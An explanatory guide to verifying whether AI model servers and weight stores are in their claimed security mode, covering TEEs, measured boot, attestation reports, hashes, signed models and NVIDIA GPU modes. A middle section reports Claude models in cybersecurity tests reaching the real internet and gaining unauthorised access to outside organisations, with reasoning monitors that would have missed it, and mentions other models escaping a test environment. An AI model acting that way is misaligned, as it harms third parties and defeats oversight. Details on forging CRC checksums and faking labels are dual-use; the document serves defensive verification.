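# How to verify what mode an AI model server or weight store is really in

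## What a mode is and what it takes to verify one

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A model server is a computer that loads the weights and uses them to answer requests, a job called inference. A weight store is the disk or cloud storage that holds the file. The mode of a server or store is the part of its current state that determines who can do what with the model. For example, a server may be in a mode where nobody, not even its administrator, can read the weights, or in one where any engineer with a login can copy them. The model may give identical answers in both modes, so a user cannot tell them apart by chatting with it.

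Many people depend on which mode a machine is in but don't run it themselves. A developer may let a customer host its model on condition that the customer never sees the weights. A company that pays for one model wants to know that it isn't getting a cheaper one. They could query the server, but the reply would be a self-report, a statement from software they have no independent reason to trust. To verify the mode, they need evidence that would have been different if the mode had been different.

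### From storage to answers

Suppose a developer wants to run a language model on a server in another company's data centre. The model has 70 billion parameters, or individual weights, so at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter the file is 140 GB. The developer ships the file encrypted and keeps the key in a key service, a program that stores keys and releases them under set rules. When the server starts up, it requests the key, and the key service has to determine whether to release it.

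Wrongly refusing to release the key causes downtime until somebody fixes the problem, but wrongly releasing it is worse and may be permanent, because refusing later doesn't undo a copy someone has already made. The key is only 32 bytes in the strongest version of AES, the usual cipher, but it decrypts all 140 GB.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how a server would load encrypted weights. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage because it is useless without the key. The server copies it into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. A loader program inside the TEE obtains the key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA's *CVM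 Image and Model Lifecycle*, part of its guide to hosting models on other people's machines, also allows the server's software image to include the encrypted file. Once the weights are loaded, serving software such as vLLM or Triton takes in prompts, runs the model and sends back answers. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* places both programs inside the protected environment.

The weights have to be decrypted somewhere along this route, since every answer involves multiplying by them. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for inference at this scale. On a conventional server, the decrypted copy is in ordinary memory, where the infrastructure provider can read anything, as the AI company Cohere warns in its *Security Model*. A TEE is supposed to prevent this, but the CPU's hardware also blocks the GPU from reading the TEE's memory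 directly. On the H100 GPU, NVIDIA explains, the driver therefore moves data across through an encrypted buffer in shared memory. The decrypted weights can end up in both the CPU's protected memory and the GPU's, so verification has to cover both.

### The facts that make up a mode

Words like "production" and "locked down" each stand for a set of facts, and two people can use the same word for different sets. It is safer to list the facts separately, as NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* does for hardware and software, with entries for firmware versions, secure boot, the GPU's confidential-computing setting and the hash of the software image. For the 70-billion-parameter server, six facts matter most.

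| Fact | Yes-or-no question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and precision | Has the server loaded the named model, at the stated number of bits per parameter? | Users get a different model or a coarser copy |
| Encryption | Do the weights stay encrypted everywhere outside protected memory? | Anyone who can read the disk or memory can copy them |
| TEE setting | Is the TEE in production mode? | In debug mode the host may inspect its memory, secrets included |
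| Safeguards | Are the filters and other controls on misuse switched on? | The model may answer requests that its developer meant to block |
| Network | Is the server cut off from all but approved connections? | Weights or prompts can leave the building |
| Use | Does the machine only serve the model, without training it? | Someone can alter the model, or train its safeguards away |

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. For example, a server can hold the right weights in a production-mode TEE with every safeguard off. A no to one question can also invalidate a yes to another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if a key service will release the decryption key to a TEE in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt the weights outside the TEE as well.

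The key service cannot check the first line when it decides whether to release the key, because the server cannot load weights that it cannot yet decrypt. At most, the key service can check the software that will load the weights and leave the loaded weights for a later check.

A mode can also have more than two possible states. *RFC 9711* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues), an internet standard for signed statements about a device's state, distinguishes five levels of debug status: enabled; disabled now; disabled since the machine started; disabled permanently for everyone but the manufacturer; and disabled permanently for everyone. If the status is "disabled now", someone could still have read or changed the memory ten minutes ago. If the statement omits debug status, the standard treats it as unreported rather than "off". The recipient also may not infer the status of one part from that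 of the whole, so a server with one CPU and eight GPUs, each a separate module in the statement, needs nine explicit answers. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, requires debug status in every attestation that follows its profile.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

The standard vocabulary for checking a remote machine comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Its *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. The attester is the system being checked, and it produces the evidence. The verifier judges that evidence, largely by comparing it with reference values, which are the measurements or settings expected for an approved mode. The relying party acts on the verifier's judgement.

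In the running example, the server is the attester and the key service is the relying party. The verifier may be a component of the key service or a separate organisation. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, Cohere uses Intel's attestation service as the verifier for its encrypted hosting. Birkholz and colleagues motivate their architecture with a case similar to the running example. In their case, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, only after the device has passed attestation.

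The verifier and the relying party are separate roles, even when one program plays both, because they make different decisions. The verifier establishes whether the evidence is genuine and what state it describes. The relying party decides whether that state is good enough to hand over a 140 GB model. That decision depends on policy, and two developers could reasonably set different policies for the same machine. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about it. By default, they have the relying party treat the attester as non-compliant until a satisfactory result arrives.

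They also separate the part of the attester that collects the facts from the part that the facts describe. Without that separation, the verifier would again be relying on the software's own report about itself.

### Hashes, signatures, nonces and TEEs

A hash is a short value computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data change. SHA-384, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 48 bytes. Changing one of the 1.12 trillion bits in the example's weight file produces a different 48 bytes. A measurement is a hash of the code or configuration that a machine loads, recorded by a component that runs before it. A verifier with the right reference value can thus recognise an approved software stack without reading any of it. In NVIDIA's design, a change to the kernel, a driver or the inference server alters the measurements, and someone must approve the new values before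 the production keys become available again. But a hash is not secret, so anyone who has seen the correct value can send it, whatever their machine is running.

Digital signatures deal with part of that problem. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a value from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the value fits that exact message. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true. If the server's ordinary software can use the key, an intruder can sign a false statement as easily as the owner can sign a true one, so security depends on where the key is kept as well as on the mathematics.

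A signature also doesn't expire by itself, so an intruder could record a signed statement on Monday, while the server is in its approved mode, and replay it on Friday after the mode has changed. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and accepts only a signed statement that contains it. Lundblade and colleagues require at least 64 bits of randomness, which gives about 18 quintillion possible values, too many for an attacker to collect answers in advance. The nonce shows only that the statement was signed recently. The machine may have recorded the measurement in it at start-up, weeks earlier.

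The TEE keeps secrets where the rest of the machine cannot reach them. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide page from the American research institute RAND, explains that the processor encrypts data on the way into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The operating system outside the TEE can read only the encrypted data. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, that runs inside a TEE. The hardware can also issue an attestation report, a signed statement of the measurements and settings of what is running in the TEE.

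All of these tools describe a state at some moment, and the relying party acts later. The interval between verifying a state and relying on it is the check-to-use gap. Birkholz and colleagues accept that the gap can't be eliminated, since the attester's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence. The relying party can still limit the gap. Suppose the nonce goes out at time *t₀* and the key service is ready to release the key at time *t₁*. The server must have signed its statement between those times, so requiring *t₁ − t₀* to be less than, say, ten seconds excludes any older signature.

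For weights, though, the model may stay in memory for weeks after the key is released, and the developer depends throughout on a state that someone checked once. A short time limit does not solve this. Either the design has to prevent the relevant facts from changing, or somebody has to keep checking them. The finer debug levels matter here because "disabled since boot" describes only the past, while the two permanent levels also constrain what can happen later.

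### Four questions for any evidence

The same four questions apply to any evidence about a mode, whether it is a status page, a signed report, a reply to a challenge or a reading from a power meter.

Two signed reports on the same cloud machine can differ in who produced them. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists reports signed by a security module that Google runs in software, and others signed by dedicated hardware in AMD or Intel processors. The first kind may be adequate for a customer who trusts Google, but it gives a developer who wants protection from the cloud provider no more assurance than the provider's word.

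A nonce shows that the signature is fresh, but the verifier also needs to know when the machine collected the facts and whether they could have changed since.

The evidence must be tied to the machine that will be used. Otherwise, an attacker with two servers, only one of them in the approved mode, could use that one to produce the evidence and have the model's key delivered to the other. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between the evidence and the environment it describes. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic provides this link by placing a temporary public key in the signed report. The key service uses it to encrypt the model's key so that only the holder of the matching private key, inside the TEE, can open it. Even then, a genuine processor running approved software in a stranger's garage could pass the same test as one in a guarded data centre, unless the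 verifier also checks which individual machine it is dealing with.

The easiest question to forget is whether the evidence covers the fact being verified, because strong evidence about one thing feels like strong evidence in general. In Google Cloud's list, the software-signed report covers the boot loader and the kernel, and the hardware-signed ones cover the hardware and firmware environment. The GPU needs a separate check. Unless someone arranges an extra measurement, this boot-time evidence doesn't cover weights that the server loads after start-up or a safeguard that an operator can switch off in a settings file.

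### Whom the check has to withstand

How strong the evidence must be depends on who might interfere with it. The four cases below are ordered from easiest to hardest to verify.

The mildest case is honest misconfiguration, such as when an engineer leaves debug mode on after a test or writes a key-release rule that also admits requests from outside the TEE. Software that reports its own settings accurately can catch many such mistakes, so even a self-report has some value here.

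The next kind of operator wants to cut costs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, observes that it is "not uncommon" for organisations to claim to run one program while others suspect them of running another. At 4 bits per parameter, the example model shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB and fits on one 80 GB GPU instead of at least two. This operator controls the server's software and writes its status messages, so the server's self-reports are weak evidence of what it is running. However, he is unlikely to attack his own processors with laboratory equipment to save on GPUs.

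An intruder with full software control is harder to withstand. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls every machine and network outside the TEE, through a break-in or an insider. TEEs are designed to protect against this attacker. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that a host administrator cannot read the protected memory or pull unencrypted weights off the disk. It also lists threats the design does not stop: vulnerable inference code inside the TEE, a malicious software image from the model's own provider, a compromised administrator of the key-release system, and side channels, which are leaks of information through timing, power use and similar signals.

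The last kind of attacker has physical access and can open the case and attach instruments to the circuit board. Published claims conflict on whether TEEs protect against this. RAND cites a statement by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves (another name for TEEs) are tamper-proof against physical access. NVIDIA excludes physical attack from what its design protects against. That exclusion deserves more weight than Vaultody's advertising, because NVIDIA would have a commercial reason to claim the protection if it could.

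A check can resist a strong opponent and still cover too little. For example, a hardware-signed report that no intruder can forge will still miss a safeguard that somebody forgot to switch on if the report doesn't cover safeguards. The key service in the example must handle both strong opponents and gaps in coverage, because the server is in another company's building, where staff can make mistakes, cut corners to save money, log in as administrator, or tamper with the hardware.

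## What systems say about themselves: flags, labels and checksums

The quickest way to learn a server's mode is to read what its own software reports. This information is usually available in several places, including status commands, configuration files and a model name in every reply. Some people also ask the model what it is. Each method gives the verifier a flag or a label, a value that some person or program wrote to describe the system.

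A flag is a claim rather than a measurement, because nothing forces it to change when the system changes. Pressure moves the needle on a gauge, but a status page shows "sealed" until a person or program updates it, even if someone unsealed the machine an hour ago. The flag is right only if a chain of people and programs has kept it up to date, and the verifier usually can't see that chain.

### Status lines, names and configuration files

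Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* explains how to check that a GPU is running in its protected setting. The customer runs a command on the virtual machine, and it should print "CC status: ON", where CC stands for confidential computing. This is a sensible check for someone who set up the machine and wants to catch his own mistakes. It is much weaker for the developer in the running example, because whoever administers the server can replace the command with a short script that always prints that line. Even when the output is accurate, it covers only one setting. Google Cloud has customers set a separate "ready" state after each reboot and check it with another command. The GPU hardware can also sign a report of its mode, which a script can't imitate.

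The model name in a server's reply is even easier to change. In vLLM, the operator can set one or more names with the "served-model-name" option. If there are several, the first appears in the "model" field of every response, according to vLLM's documentation. If the operator sets none, the field shows the name or path of the model they told vLLM to load. Operators have honest reasons to set a name, such as keeping customers' programs working after the files move. But this name would stay the same if the operator swapped the 140 GB model for its 35 GB version. The documentation also lists a "dummy" loading option for performance tests, which fills the model with random numbers, so the server would return gibberish under the model's usual name.

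Some providers add a fingerprint to their replies, a short code for the configuration that produced the reply. Microsoft tells customers to use it to monitor backend changes, since repeating a request with the same random seed doesn't guarantee the same answer. A new code shows that the provider has reported a change, but not what changed. An unchanged code is weaker evidence, because the provider generates the code and could change the backend without updating it.

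A configuration file can be wrong about a running server even when everyone is honest. vLLM can read its options from a file when it starts, so the file records what someone wanted the server to do at its next start. If the server has been running since Monday and an engineer changes the mode in the file on Tuesday, the file won't match the server until it restarts.

A label can also be too coarse. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows how a customer can send a request that names one model, Claude Fable 5, and lists another, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback if the first refuses. Anthropic says that in its chat product, the safety checks on Claude Opus 5 also read files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a switch to a less capable model. The model named at the start of a conversation may therefore not have written every answer, even though nobody has deceived anyone.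 The testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helps by recording which model served each answer. But the switch happens on Anthropic's servers, so the tool can record only what Anthropic reports in its reply.

Labels are usually right. *Forty Questions* (2026) presents a method for identifying a model from its one-word answers. Of 96 endpoints (addresses that each serve a model), 92 matched the name they claimed. That might satisfy a customer choosing a provider, but a developer about to hand over weights needs stronger evidence, because an operator who plans to steal them will make sure the labels look right.

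### Asking the model

A language model cannot look up which weights it consists of. When asked its name, it generates an answer from patterns in its training data and any instructions that precede the question. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models and found that seven (25.93%) misstated their identity. These models' answers differed enough from those of the models they named that the researchers suspected hallucination rather than copying. They attribute most mistakes to poor training, since a model that was not trained to give its own name may give one that was common in its training data.

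Newer models are no better at giving their exact names. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each.

| What the model answered | Share of 250 replies |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series only | 12.8% |
| The right company or family only | 43.6% |
| A wrong model from the right company | 10.4% |
| A model from another company | 25.2% |

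All 20 exact answers came from two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Asking repeatedly doesn't help, because wrong answers can be as stable as right ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave its name as "gpt-4o-mini" ten times out of ten, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave its name as GPT-5 just as often. Yan and colleagues graded the replies against the names in their own API requests, so if a provider had secretly served a different model, a "wrong" answer might have been right. Given how many labels *Forty Questions* found to be accurate, this probably explains only a small part of the errors.

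*Say Shibboleth* (2026) found a higher error rate among AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks. The agents had to give a model name in three traps, and 7,854 of their 16,925 answers (46%) gave a name other than that of the model writing. Some of these were hardly attempts at an answer, since the ten most common false names included a single letter and the name of the software around the model.

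The best results for self-identification come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four of them, and they gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact name. The family is not enough to verify a mode, because an operator who wants to save money would most likely substitute a smaller model from the same family or a coarser copy of the same model. Even an exact name would not distinguish the coarser copy from the original, because both learned the same name. An operator can also add a hidden instruction that tells the model to give whatever name the customer expects.

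### A test environment in the wrong mode

False statements about the network can do more harm than false names. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) concerns tests of how well its Claude models can hack, in which a model has to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment. In three incidents, a model searched for its target on the real internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems.

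This was honest misconfiguration, the mildest of the four cases a check may have to withstand. Someone had typed a sentence into the prompt, but nothing connected it to the network settings, and neither company knew it was false.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic discovered the error only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found the three incidents, which involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

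The number of runs with the wrong mode may be higher than six, because that count includes only runs in which a model got into somebody's systems. Anthropic later reported that the automated search in its first review had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so prompts with the false statement had been in use for about six months when the July review began. The incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

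The investigators had also relied on a self-report. In July they wrote that the models believed they were in a simulation, because the models repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. Anthropic now regrets making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". When it re-ran one incident with clearer signs that the network was real, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, still took harmful actions and stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tested new monitoring programs that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The prompt's untested claim would thus have passed through the model's reasoning to the monitor.

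Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation, and does the same internally. By default, the only connection out of the environment leads to the model itself. A new program monitors for unexpected internet access and escape attempts. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

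Under the revised rules, prompts should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies. The instruction doesn't show whether the connection is closed, so someone has to check by trying to connect before the run starts.

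### CRCs and cryptographic hashes

A checksum seems like a better self-report because a program computes it from the data. The developer in the example could publish the checksum of the weight file and ask the server to compute the checksum of its copy. How much a match proves depends first on the kind of checksum.

The cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a common, fast checksum. It treats the file as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed public divisor and keeps the remainder. The division uses arithmetic without carrying or borrowing, so subtracting the divisor means flipping the bits where the divisor has a 1. For example, if the message is 1101 and the divisor is 1011, three zeros are added to the end of the message to make room for the remainder, and the division starts from 1101000.

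| Number | Divisor, shifted into place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1101000 | 1011000 | 0110000 |
| 0110000 | 0101100 | 0011100 |
| 0011100 | 0010110 | 0001010 |
| 0001010 | 0001011 | 0000001 |

The remainder is 001, which becomes the checksum. If a faulty cable changes the message to 1100, the remainder becomes 010 and the receiver detects the error. CRC-32, a widely used version with a 32-bit remainder, detects any damage confined to 32 consecutive bits. It misses only about one in 4.3 billion cases of more scattered random damage.

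A CRC offers no protection against someone who changes the file on purpose. The message 0110 also has the checksum 001, as the second row of the table shows, because its division starts at 0110000 and continues as before. Anyone can find a message with the same checksum by flipping bits in the pattern of the divisor. With CRC-32, a forger can make any changes and then solve a small set of linear equations to find which other bits to flip to restore the old checksum. In the 70-billion-parameter model, flipping the lowest-order bit in a few dozen weights would be enough, with negligible effect on the answers.

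A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 mixes the data in a way that leaves no such equations to solve. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given 256-bit output. Even the easier task of finding any two files with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. If the verifier computes the SHA-256 hash of a file he holds and it matches the published value, he can be confident that he has the right file.

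### When a matching hash doesn't prove the mode

Someone verifying a remote server has no direct access to the file, so they have to request its hash from the server. Since the correct hash is public, an operator running the 35 GB copy can send that hash without computing anything.

A server can also report an old hash. The hash of an unchanged file is always the same, so a server can compute it once and store it. Honest servers have a reason to do this, since reading 140 GB at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. But if someone later replaces the file, the stored hash still matches the expected one. A verifier can prevent this by sending a nonce that the server has to hash together with the file, so a previously stored hash won't match.

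Even if the server honestly hashes the file at the moment of the request, the model answers from a copy in memory, which may differ from the file on disk. An operator could load one file and keep another on disk for inspection. The two can also differ without any trickery. For example, vLLM by default converts 32-bit weights to 16 bits when it loads them.

Finally, the right weights can run with the wrong settings. vLLM lets an operator load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour, from a separate file, or replace the chat template, which determines how the software arranges a conversation before the model reads it. Neither changes the hash of the main weight file. Most of the six facts that make up the example server's mode can also change without affecting that hash. The filters that screen requests for misuse, for example, are often separate programs,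 as they are at Anthropic, whose models ran without them in the July incidents. The hash is the same whether the filters are on or off and whether the network is open or closed.

### Honest changes that alter the hash

A mismatch can be as misleading as a match, because operators routinely change how they store a model.

One such change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest one available. If the available values are 0.02 apart, for example, 0.137 and 0.142 both become 0.14. Nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded ones, so a verifier who has only the original file's hash cannot use it to check the quantized file. The verifier needs either a reference hash for the quantized file from someone they trust, or the original file and the exact quantization procedure, so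 that they can recreate the quantized file and hash it.

Splitting the model is more common still, because 140 GB doesn't fit on one 80 GB GPU. If the operator divides the weights evenly among eight GPUs, each holds about 17.5 GB, and none of the eight pieces has the hash of the whole file. Converting the file to another format also changes the hash, even when every weight stays the same. vLLM can load safetensors and PyTorch files, among others, and each format arranges the weights and their metadata differently.

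The developer can approve several versions in advance, but the list grows quickly. Three levels of precision, two file formats and splits across two, four or eight GPUs give 18 combinations, each with its own set of hashes. Hashing every block of weights separately, in a fixed order and number format, would remove the differences caused by file format and, with some care, those caused by splitting. Quantized copies would still need their own reference values. Without such preparation, a verifier will either reject many honest servers over harmless mismatches or excuse the mismatches and accept a substituted model.

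### Signed model files

A reference hash is only useful if the verifier knows that it came from the model's developer. An intruder who can replace the weights on a download page can often also replace the hash next to them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced software that addresses this problem. The software comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and works with models of any format and size.

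According to OpenSSF, the signature format contains a manifest that lists every file in the model with its hash, and a digital signature that covers the whole manifest. Both are stored in a file separate from the model, so the developer can sign the model without altering it. According to the software's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program first checks that the signature is valid, then hashes the model's files again and compares the results with the manifest. NVIDIA signs its models this way so that a user verifies the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model) as a unit. The check therefore fails if someone alters only the configuration file, a change that a hash of the weights alone would miss.

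The signature's reliability depends on the security of the signer's key or account. Developers can sign with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. Sigstore lists compromised identities and identity providers among the problems it doesn't protect against. A signature also stays valid after the developer finds a flaw in that version of the model, so the verifier needs a separate way to learn which versions the developer still approves.

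Even when a model is signed, the operator still performs the check, so it can show a successful verification and then serve a different model, or the signed one with its filters off. In the running example, the loader inside the TEE could verify the signature after it decrypts the weights and refuse to pass on anything that fails. That would be a good check if the developer knew that the approved loader was running in a TEE that the operator couldn't inspect or alter. The loader's own report can't establish this, because a modified loader could send the same report.

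## How hardware-signed attestation reports a mode

In hardware-signed attestation, a component that starts before the loader, rather than the loader itself, records which loader is running. The processor's hardware keeps the loader from using the key that signs the record. The processor's manufacturer certifies the key, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer but not the operator.

Suppose the example server has an Intel processor and runs its loader in a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. The server starts collecting evidence when it powers on, long before the key service requests any.

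### Measured boot

In a measured boot, each program hashes, or "measures", the next one before starting it. The chain has to begin in hardware because there is no earlier program to check the first one. On a TDX server, as Intel explains, the processor measures the TDX module, a piece of Intel software that separates confidential virtual machines from the host. The module measures a virtual machine's initial memory contents, including its firmware. The firmware then measures the kernel and its command line (the settings it receives at start-up), and so on up to the loader.

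These hashes would be useless if an intruder's program could overwrite them later. They therefore go into registers that software can extend but not set. Extending a register means replacing its value according to this rule:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-384, and || means joining two values end to end. The register starts at zero. After the machine starts firmware *f* and then kernel *k*, the register contains H(H(0 || *f*) || *k*). If the machine starts a modified kernel *k′* instead, the register contains H(H(0 || *f*) || *k′*). The modified kernel can extend the register any number of times, but to restore the expected value it would have to find a measurement that hashes to those 48 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Starting *k* before *f* also gives a different value.

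The register stays at 48 bytes however many programs the machine starts. To learn which programs it started, a verifier can request the log of individual measurements and repeat the calculation. If the result matches the register, nobody has altered the log.

The chain covers only what has been measured, so if an approved kernel starts a program without hashing it, no register changes. TDX has one register for the launch measurement and four that software can extend afterwards. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for its verification service, Intel Trust Authority, the last of the four is still zero, so no program has extended it.

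### Tying a key to the report

When the loader requests the key to the weights, the key service sends it a nonce. The loader generates a temporary key pair in protected memory, hashes the nonce together with the public key, and asks the TDX module for a report that includes the hash. The hash goes in a 64-byte field called report data, which is just long enough for a SHA-512 hash. The report also contains the measurement registers and the virtual machine's settings. Only the same machine can check the report in this form. According to the documentation of QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, an Intel component called the Quoting Enclave converts the report into a "quote" that a remote verifier can check.

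The server sends the quote with the nonce and the public key. The key service rehashes the nonce and public key and compares the result with the report data. If an operator in the middle substitutes his own public key, the hash no longer matches. A match shows that software inside this TEE submitted this public key after the nonce arrived. The key service can then encrypt the model's key so that only this TEE can read it.

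A user who wants to send confidential prompts can tie an encrypted connection to the report in the same way.

### From a valid signature to a verdict

The verifier first checks the certificates, which link the key that signed the quote to the manufacturer's root key. It must also check whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them, since a stolen key still produces valid signatures.

The firmware version also matters, because a genuine processor can run old firmware with known flaws and still produce a valid signature. Intel's sample result describes such a server. Debug mode is off, but the firmware status is "OutOfDate" and the result lists six security advisories. Intel's service issued the result anyway, so a key service that checked only for a valid Intel signature would accept the server. The result also expires after 300 seconds, which limits the gap between check and use.

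The verifier then compares the measurements with its reference values. A match shows that the server started approved code, but not that the code is safe. If the approved version of the inference software has a flaw that lets a crafted prompt run commands, every server running it will still pass. The people who choose the reference values have to inspect the code before approving it, and withdraw its reference value when somebody finds a flaw.

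Last come the settings, where some of the mode appears directly.

### The debug setting in Intel and AMD reports

A TDX report contains eight bytes of attributes, and bit 0 is the debug bit. According to QEMU's documentation, when this bit is set, the host can access the virtual machine's private memory and processor state through dedicated calls. In Intel's sample, the attributes are 0000001000000000 in hexadecimal, with the lowest byte first. The same machine in debug mode would report 0100001000000000, which differs only in the second digit.

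An SEV-SNP report contains the guest policy, a number that sets the rules for the virtual machine. Bit 19 of the policy determines whether the host may use debugging commands. A common policy value is 0x30000, which becomes 0xB0000 if debugging is allowed.

In both designs, whoever creates the virtual machine chooses the setting, which stays fixed until the machine shuts down. This makes it better evidence about the following weeks than most settings are. An operator who wants debug mode has to start a new virtual machine, which needs its own attestation before it can get the key.

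The same firmware produces the same launch measurement whether debugging is on or off, so a verifier who compares only measurements will accept a machine even when debugging lets the host read its memory.

A TDX report has no field for most of the other facts in the example server's mode, such as whether the misuse filters are on or whether the network is closed. The verifier can learn these only through the measurements, and only if the measured software includes the filter program, its settings and the firewall rules.

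### NVIDIA's three GPU modes

The GPU needs its own check because its memory will also contain the decrypted weights. NVIDIA defines three confidential-computing modes for the H100. In CC-Off, none of the protections are active. In CC-On, all the firewalls are active, and the performance counters are disabled because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is computing. CC-DevTools relaxes the protections that would prevent developers from profiling and tracing their code.

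A GPU can accept work without being in CC-On, the safe mode. In CC-On, the driver refuses all work until the user or NVIDIA's attestation software sets a "ready" bit. In DevTools mode, this bit is set automatically, according to NVIDIA's release notes. A customer who checks only the ready bit is therefore using a test that the less secure mode passes more easily. NVIDIA recommends attesting the GPU before giving it any work, and the attestation evidence identifies a GPU that started in DevTools mode.

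The design is proprietary, so much of what outsiders know about it comes from reverse engineering. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) studied H100s at IBM and Ohio State University by intercepting traffic between the driver and the GPU. The GPU can store its mode setting in an attached memory chip, but a change takes effect only at the next reset, so the stored setting and the actual mode may differ until then.

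The researchers also tested whether the mode restricts access to the GPU. Their program read all 16 MB of the GPU's control register window, four bytes at a time, as an attacker on the host might. With protection off, 7.94% of the 4.2 million fields returned a value. With protection on, only 0.02% did (1,042 fields), and nearly all the others returned zero. This independently supports NVIDIA's claim that CC-On closes off most of the GPU, but the researchers could not tell what the 1,042 fields control because NVIDIA doesn't publish the specifications.

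Signed firmware alone doesn't establish the mode, because the firmware would be authentic in any of the three modes. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone with access to the host can freely change the GPU's confidential-computing settings. The firmware could also be out of date, since a version keeps its signature after NVIDIA revokes it.

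The GPU therefore signs a report as well. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, and three more certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root. The verifier gets three of the five certificates from the driver, including the root, but replaces that root with its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a complete chain of false certificates.

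After checking signatures and revocation, the verifier compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes in two signed files, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU). The result includes the debug status in a field called "dbgstat". The standard by Lundblade and colleagues distinguishes "disabled now" from "disabled since boot", but NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* allows only two values for this field, enabled and disabled.

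A mismatch in the measurements is harder to interpret than a match. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists DevTools mode and unsupported driver or VBIOS versions as possible causes. Some H100-generation GPUs can also repair themselves by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel. They continue to work normally, but NVIDIA warns that the repair changes their measurements, and drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate. The key service should still refuse the key, because it can't distinguish a repaired GPU from a compromised one until somebody updates the driver. But the operator shouldn't treat the failure as proof of an attack.

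### Why the CPU and GPU evidence must be joined

Either report can be flawless while the weights are exposed on the other side. If the virtual machine is sealed but the GPU is in CC-Off, an administrator on the host can read the weights from the GPU's memory. If the GPU is protected but connected to an ordinary virtual machine, the host can read the weights from the CPU's memory before they reach the GPU. Red Hat (2026), a software company, lists four conditions for extending the CPU's protection to a GPU: the GPU must support confidential computing, start in that mode, have a secure connection to the CPU's TEE, and be attested before use.

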